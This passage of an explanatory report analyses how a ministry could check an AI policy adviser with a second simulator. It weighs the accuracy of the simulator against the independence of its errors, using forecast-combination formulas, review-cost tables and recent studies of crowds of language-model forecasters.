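| Correlation after correcting for noise | 0.25 (−0.32 to 0.61), with v = 4 |
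| Large adviser errors that the simulator exposed | 5 of 9 |
| Assumptions about independence | Trial errors unrelated to either system's errors |
| Contact between the systems | Adviser had no access to the simulator |

The report applies only to the versions tested. Asking the same model again changes little, since Vivalt's repeated forecasts had an average correlation of 97 per cent with the originals. But a new version of the adviser may make different errors, so the ministry will need new trials to test it, just as it needs a new wave of panel interviews.

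## How much accuracy to give up for independence

Suppose the ministry can afford only one of two simulators. One is a language model that forecasts policy effects as accurately as the adviser, but its errors correlate with the adviser's at 0.8. The other is a simple household model whose typical errors are twice as large but unrelated to the adviser's. Researchers who combine AI models disagree about which kind of model is better to add to an existing one.

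Some results favour accuracy over independence. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model often beat combining answers from different models, particularly when the models varied in quality. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) had every trio from a pool of 15 models vote on hard questions. On average, the vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

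The results that favour independence mostly compare models of similar accuracy. Chen found that groups of three comparable models were about 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best model alone. Errors in the mixed groups correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers. On a set of maths problems, the gain was only 2 points and could have been due to chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) chose groups of five from 38 models, using diversity estimated from their replies to open-ended prompts. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of equal ability.

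Independence therefore seems worth having when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Using the ministry's household model does reduce accuracy, and whether its independence is worth that loss depends on what officials do with its predictions.

### Averaging two predictions

The economists Bates and Granger worked out the best weighted average of two forecasts in 1969. In their example, which *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010) reprints, a combination of two sets of airline passenger forecasts could have a lower average squared error than either set. If officials give the simulator a weight of w and the adviser 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

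(1 − w)²σₐ² + w²σₛ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₐσₛ,

where σₐ and σₛ are the standard deviations of the adviser's and simulator's errors and ρ is their correlation. The formula assumes that both systems are unbiased, meaning right on average. The weight that makes the variance smallest is

w = (σₐ² − ρσₐσₛ) / (σₐ² + σₛ² − 2ρσₐσₛ),

and the variance is then

σₐ²σₛ²(1 − ρ²) / (σₐ² + σₛ² − 2ρσₐσₛ).

If σₐ is 1, the adviser alone has a variance of 1. Adding the language model reduces this to 0.90, and adding the household model reduces it to 0.80. The household model is less accurate but reduces the variance more, provided its errors are unrelated to the adviser's. If they correlate at 0.5, the household model adds nothing, because its weight falls to zero when ρ equals σₐ/σₛ. The table shows the variance for other simulators, leaving out any that would get a negative weight.

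| Simulator's typical error (adviser's = 1) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fully independent simulator can have three times the adviser's error and still be as useful as one that matches the adviser's accuracy but whose errors correlate with the adviser's at 0.8. In general, the two are equally useful when the independent simulator's error is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times the adviser's, where ρ is the correlation between the other simulator's errors and the adviser's. If ρ were 0.39, the average correlation between Kohli's nine language models, the ministry could accept an error only 1.5 times the adviser's. The acceptable error also falls quickly if the simulator isn't fully independent. If its errors correlated with the adviser's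 at 0.25, it could have only about 1.75 times the adviser's error and still be as useful as the simulator with a correlation of 0.8.

An error correlation of 0.8 is not unusual, even among human forecasters. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses a survey of professional forecasts of US growth and inflation since 1968, and estimates the average error correlation at the shortest horizon as 0.80 for growth and 0.58 for inflation. Some of this correlation must come from shocks that nobody could have foreseen. Averaging five forecasters cuts the squared error to 84 per cent of one forecaster's for growth and 66 per cent for inflation, and no number of similar forecasters could cut it below 80 and 58 per cent.

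How much accuracy to give up for independence depends partly on the number of simulators. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, the most accurate type of forecaster should make up most of a small group, but a large group should consist mainly of the type whose members' errors are least alike. A ministry with one simulator should therefore give more weight to accuracy than a ministry that can run fifty.

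### Weights from limited data

Officials have to estimate the weights from past policies. If they measure a correlation of 0.5 across 30 policies, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73, so officials couldn't tell whether the household model deserved any weight. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that weights based only on past accuracy have generally done better than weights that also use estimated correlations, because the correlations are hard to estimate.

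Ignoring correlation can make the combined prediction worse than the adviser's alone. Weights based only on accuracy would give the household model 0.2, which would be the best weight if its errors were independent of the adviser's. If the errors correlated at 0.5, the combined variance would be 1.12, higher than the adviser's. A plain average would be worse still, with a variance of 1.25 even if the errors were independent. The language model is safer in this respect, because the best weight for two equally accurate predictions is one half whatever their correlation.

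When ρ is greater than σₐ/σₛ, the formula gives the simulator a negative weight. If the household model's errors correlated with the adviser's at 0.8, its weight would be −1/3, so officials would move their estimate away from its prediction. This can work because such a simulator exaggerates the adviser's mistakes and so helps reveal them. The variance would be 0.80, but if the true correlation were 0.5, the same weights would give 1.33. A ministry with few known outcomes should probably set negative weights to zero.

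### The simulator as an alarm

Many officials will follow the adviser unless the simulator disagrees, in which case they will order a review rather than average the two predictions. In the earlier table of 100 policies, where each system was wrong on 30, the correlated simulator contradicted the adviser on 9 of the adviser's 30 errors. An equally accurate simulator with independent errors would contradict it on 21. It would also raise more false alarms, contradicting the adviser on 21 of the adviser's 70 correct predictions instead of 9.

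Suppose a review costs €1 million and always finds the right answer. The table gives the total cost for 100 policies, in millions of euros, when each missed error costs €1.5 million, €4 million or €10 million. The cost of reviews includes reviews that find an error.

| Check | Errors caught (of 30) | False alarms (of 70) | €1.5m per miss | €4m per miss | €10m per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 0 | 45 | 120 | 300 |
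| Correlated simulator, wrong on 30 | 9 | 9 | 49.5 | 102 | 228 |
| Independent simulator, wrong on 30 | 21 | 21 | 55.5 | 78 | 132 |
| Independent simulator, wrong on 40 | 18 | 28 | 64 | 94 | 166 |
| Coin toss | 15 | 35 | 72.5 | 110 | 200 |
| Review everything | 30 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The correlated simulator is never the cheapest option. When two equally accurate systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is wrong half the time, so half of all alarms are false whatever the correlation. Acting on alarms is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than two reviews, and in that case the independent simulator is better because it finds more errors. If a missed error costs more than about 6.4 reviews, the ministry should review everything.

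The less accurate independent simulator beats the correlated one when missing an error is worse than doing about 3.1 reviews. Below that, its 28 false alarms outweigh the benefit of the extra errors it catches. These figures treat all errors as equally harmful, but a ministry may lose far more by funding a useless subsidy than by rejecting a good one. It could then review only the disagreements in which the adviser favours spending.

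For numerical forecasts, the weight w is also the share of a gap between the model and the adviser that officials should expect to be the adviser's error. If the adviser forecasts 8 points and the household model forecasts 3, w is 0.2, so the best estimate is 7. If the language model forecast 3 instead, the best estimate would be 5.5, but that model would rarely differ from the adviser by so much. Its forecasts typically differ from the adviser's by 0.63 times the adviser's typical error, compared with 2.24 times for the household model. The household model's gaps explain 20 per cent of the variance in the adviser's errors and the language model's explain 10 per cent, which matches the reductions from averaging.

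### Evidence from forecasting

Two studies from 2026 tested how accuracy and independence affect groups of language models that forecast events. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, such as whether Greenland would announce a date for an independence referendum. The forecasts came from four commercial and open models and one model fine-tuned for forecasting. The researchers averaged five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model, and scored all 101 possible combinations of models.

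The best group had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, yet it was the hardest to replace. The best group without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

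This supports choosing an unusual partner but gives little guidance on how much accuracy to give up, because the five models' individual scores were within a few points of one another. Aitchison and colleagues also measured how much the models' predictions differed, not how much their errors did, and they picked the best group using the same questions on which they scored it. They give no confidence intervals and treat only the ranking of contributions as robust.

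In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models, ranging in ability from the small Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, forecast 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven used 160 older questions to fit weights for combining the forecasts, then tested the weights on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended. Forecasts were judged by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. A weighted combination scored 0.241 and the plain average 0.313.

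The size of each model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) but hardly at all to its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance. Nine models got negative weights, which a ministry with 30 outcomes could not estimate reliably. The weighted combination did only slightly better than always answering 50 per cent, which would have scored 0.25, and the plain average did worse.

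Douven's results on contamination may be more useful to the ministry. On the 208 questions first collected, many of which the newer models could have read about, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 35.8 per cent higher (worse) than the average of the ten cloud-based models. On the 94 clean questions the difference was 8.9 per cent, and Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. A ministry that compares simulators on published policies could overestimate how much accuracy it loses by choosing a smaller model with a separate lineage, because part of the larger model's apparent accuracy comes from memory.

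Both studies test forecasts of events rather than of policy effects. Everyone can eventually see whether Greenland announced a date, but researchers can only estimate a policy's effect. All the forecasters were language models, though Douven compared them with human traders on Manifold, whose price in August 2025 had a Brier score of 0.132, half that of the models' average. People can evidently be more accurate than the models as well as different from them, but traders who bet repeatedly and react to one another are unlike parents answering a questionnaire.

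### Shared bias and useless independence

The formula for the best average assumes unbiased predictions. No choice of weights can remove a bias that both systems share, because the weights add up to 1, and such a bias doesn't trigger an alarm either. Officials can estimate the bias from known outcomes and subtract it, but they must then assume it will be the same for the next policy.

Avoiding a shared bias can justify giving up much more accuracy. Suppose the adviser overstates effects by 5 points on average and its other errors have a variance of 4, so its average squared error is 29 (5² + 4). Averaging it with a simulator that has the same bias and variance, but is otherwise independent, reduces this only to 27. An unbiased simulator with an error variance of 36 is less accurate than the adviser, but averaging the two reduces the squared error to 16.25. If a ministry suspects that its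 adviser and simulator are both too optimistic about subsidies, removing that shared bias is a better reason to pay for a panel or a household model than any difference in ρ.

A simulator needs to be informative as well as different from the adviser. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) notes that combining helps to the extent that the forecasts contain "useful and independent information". The coin in the alarm table is independent of the adviser, but following it means reviewing half the policies at random. Adding an independent simulator with ten times the adviser's error would reduce the variance only from 1 to 0.99.

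An identity that Aitchison and colleagues use shows why disagreement alone can mislead. The squared error of a plain average of forecasts equals the forecasts' average squared error minus their average squared distance from that average. If the true effect is 3 points, the adviser forecasts 8 and the simulator forecasts 2, the squared error of their average is 13 − 9 = 4. If the simulator instead forecasts 18, the two disagree more, but the squared error rises to 125 − 25 = 100. Officials should ask for evidence that a simulator predicts something correctly before they credit it for disagreeing.

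### Combining simulators of different kinds

A ministry with a larger budget could use each simulator for what it does best. It could use a panel to estimate how families would first react to a subsidy, then an economic model to calculate how those reactions change wages. If the panel predicts a rise of 8 points and the model predicts that higher child wages would remove 15 per cent of that gain, the final forecast is a rise of 6.8 points.

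This forecast covers more than either simulator could alone, but it includes the panel's errors. If parents said yes out of politeness and the true first reaction is 3 points, the forecast should have been about 2.6. An official who saw 8 from the adviser, 8 from the panel and 6.8 from the economic model might think three separate sources roughly agree, but the last two both depend on the panel's answers. If the panel's typical error is 3 points and the economic model adds an unrelated error of 1 point, the errors of the panel and the final forecast correlate at about 0.93. Officials should therefore count the panel and the final forecast as one predictor, and can't use them as the two independent systems needed to estimate the adviser's error correlation without outcome data.

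Using one half of the panel to feed the model and the other to test it separates only the sampling errors, because both halves would include parents who answer politely. School registers or a small trial would make a better test. Alternatively, the economic model could predict first reactions from data on incomes and wages, without the panel. The ministry would then have two forecasts with largely separate errors, though the panel's forecast would still leave out the effect on wages.

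Language models can also feed numerical models, for example by turning news reports into a number that a forecasting model uses. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviews such hybrids and reports mixed evidence that the language model helps. In one study, removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it, while a larger re-evaluation found a benefit. In a policy check, the language model may also introduce the adviser's mistakes into the simulator. The ministry should run the simulator with and without the language model and keep it only if the gain in accuracy is worth the added correlation with the adviser's errors.

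Another way to save money is to run a cheap simulator on every proposal and a panel only when the simulator disagrees with the adviser. But then errors the two systems share would never reach the panel. In the 100-policy example, the correlated simulator agreed with the adviser on 82 policies, and both were wrong on 21 of those. Sending a random tenth of the agreements to a panel would add about eight panels and cover only about two of the 21 shared errors, but over time that would be enough to reveal that such errors exist.

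Chen points out that no vote can be right when every member is wrong, and that with three or more systems, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often this happens. Three systems that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all be wrong at once in anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent of cases. In Chen's data, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. All the models tested on 79 science questions got the same 10 wrong when they had to write their own answers, but when they could choose from a list, there was no question that they all got wrong. A ministry that lets three simulators vote should therefore count how often all of them fail, and test them on questions in the form it will use.
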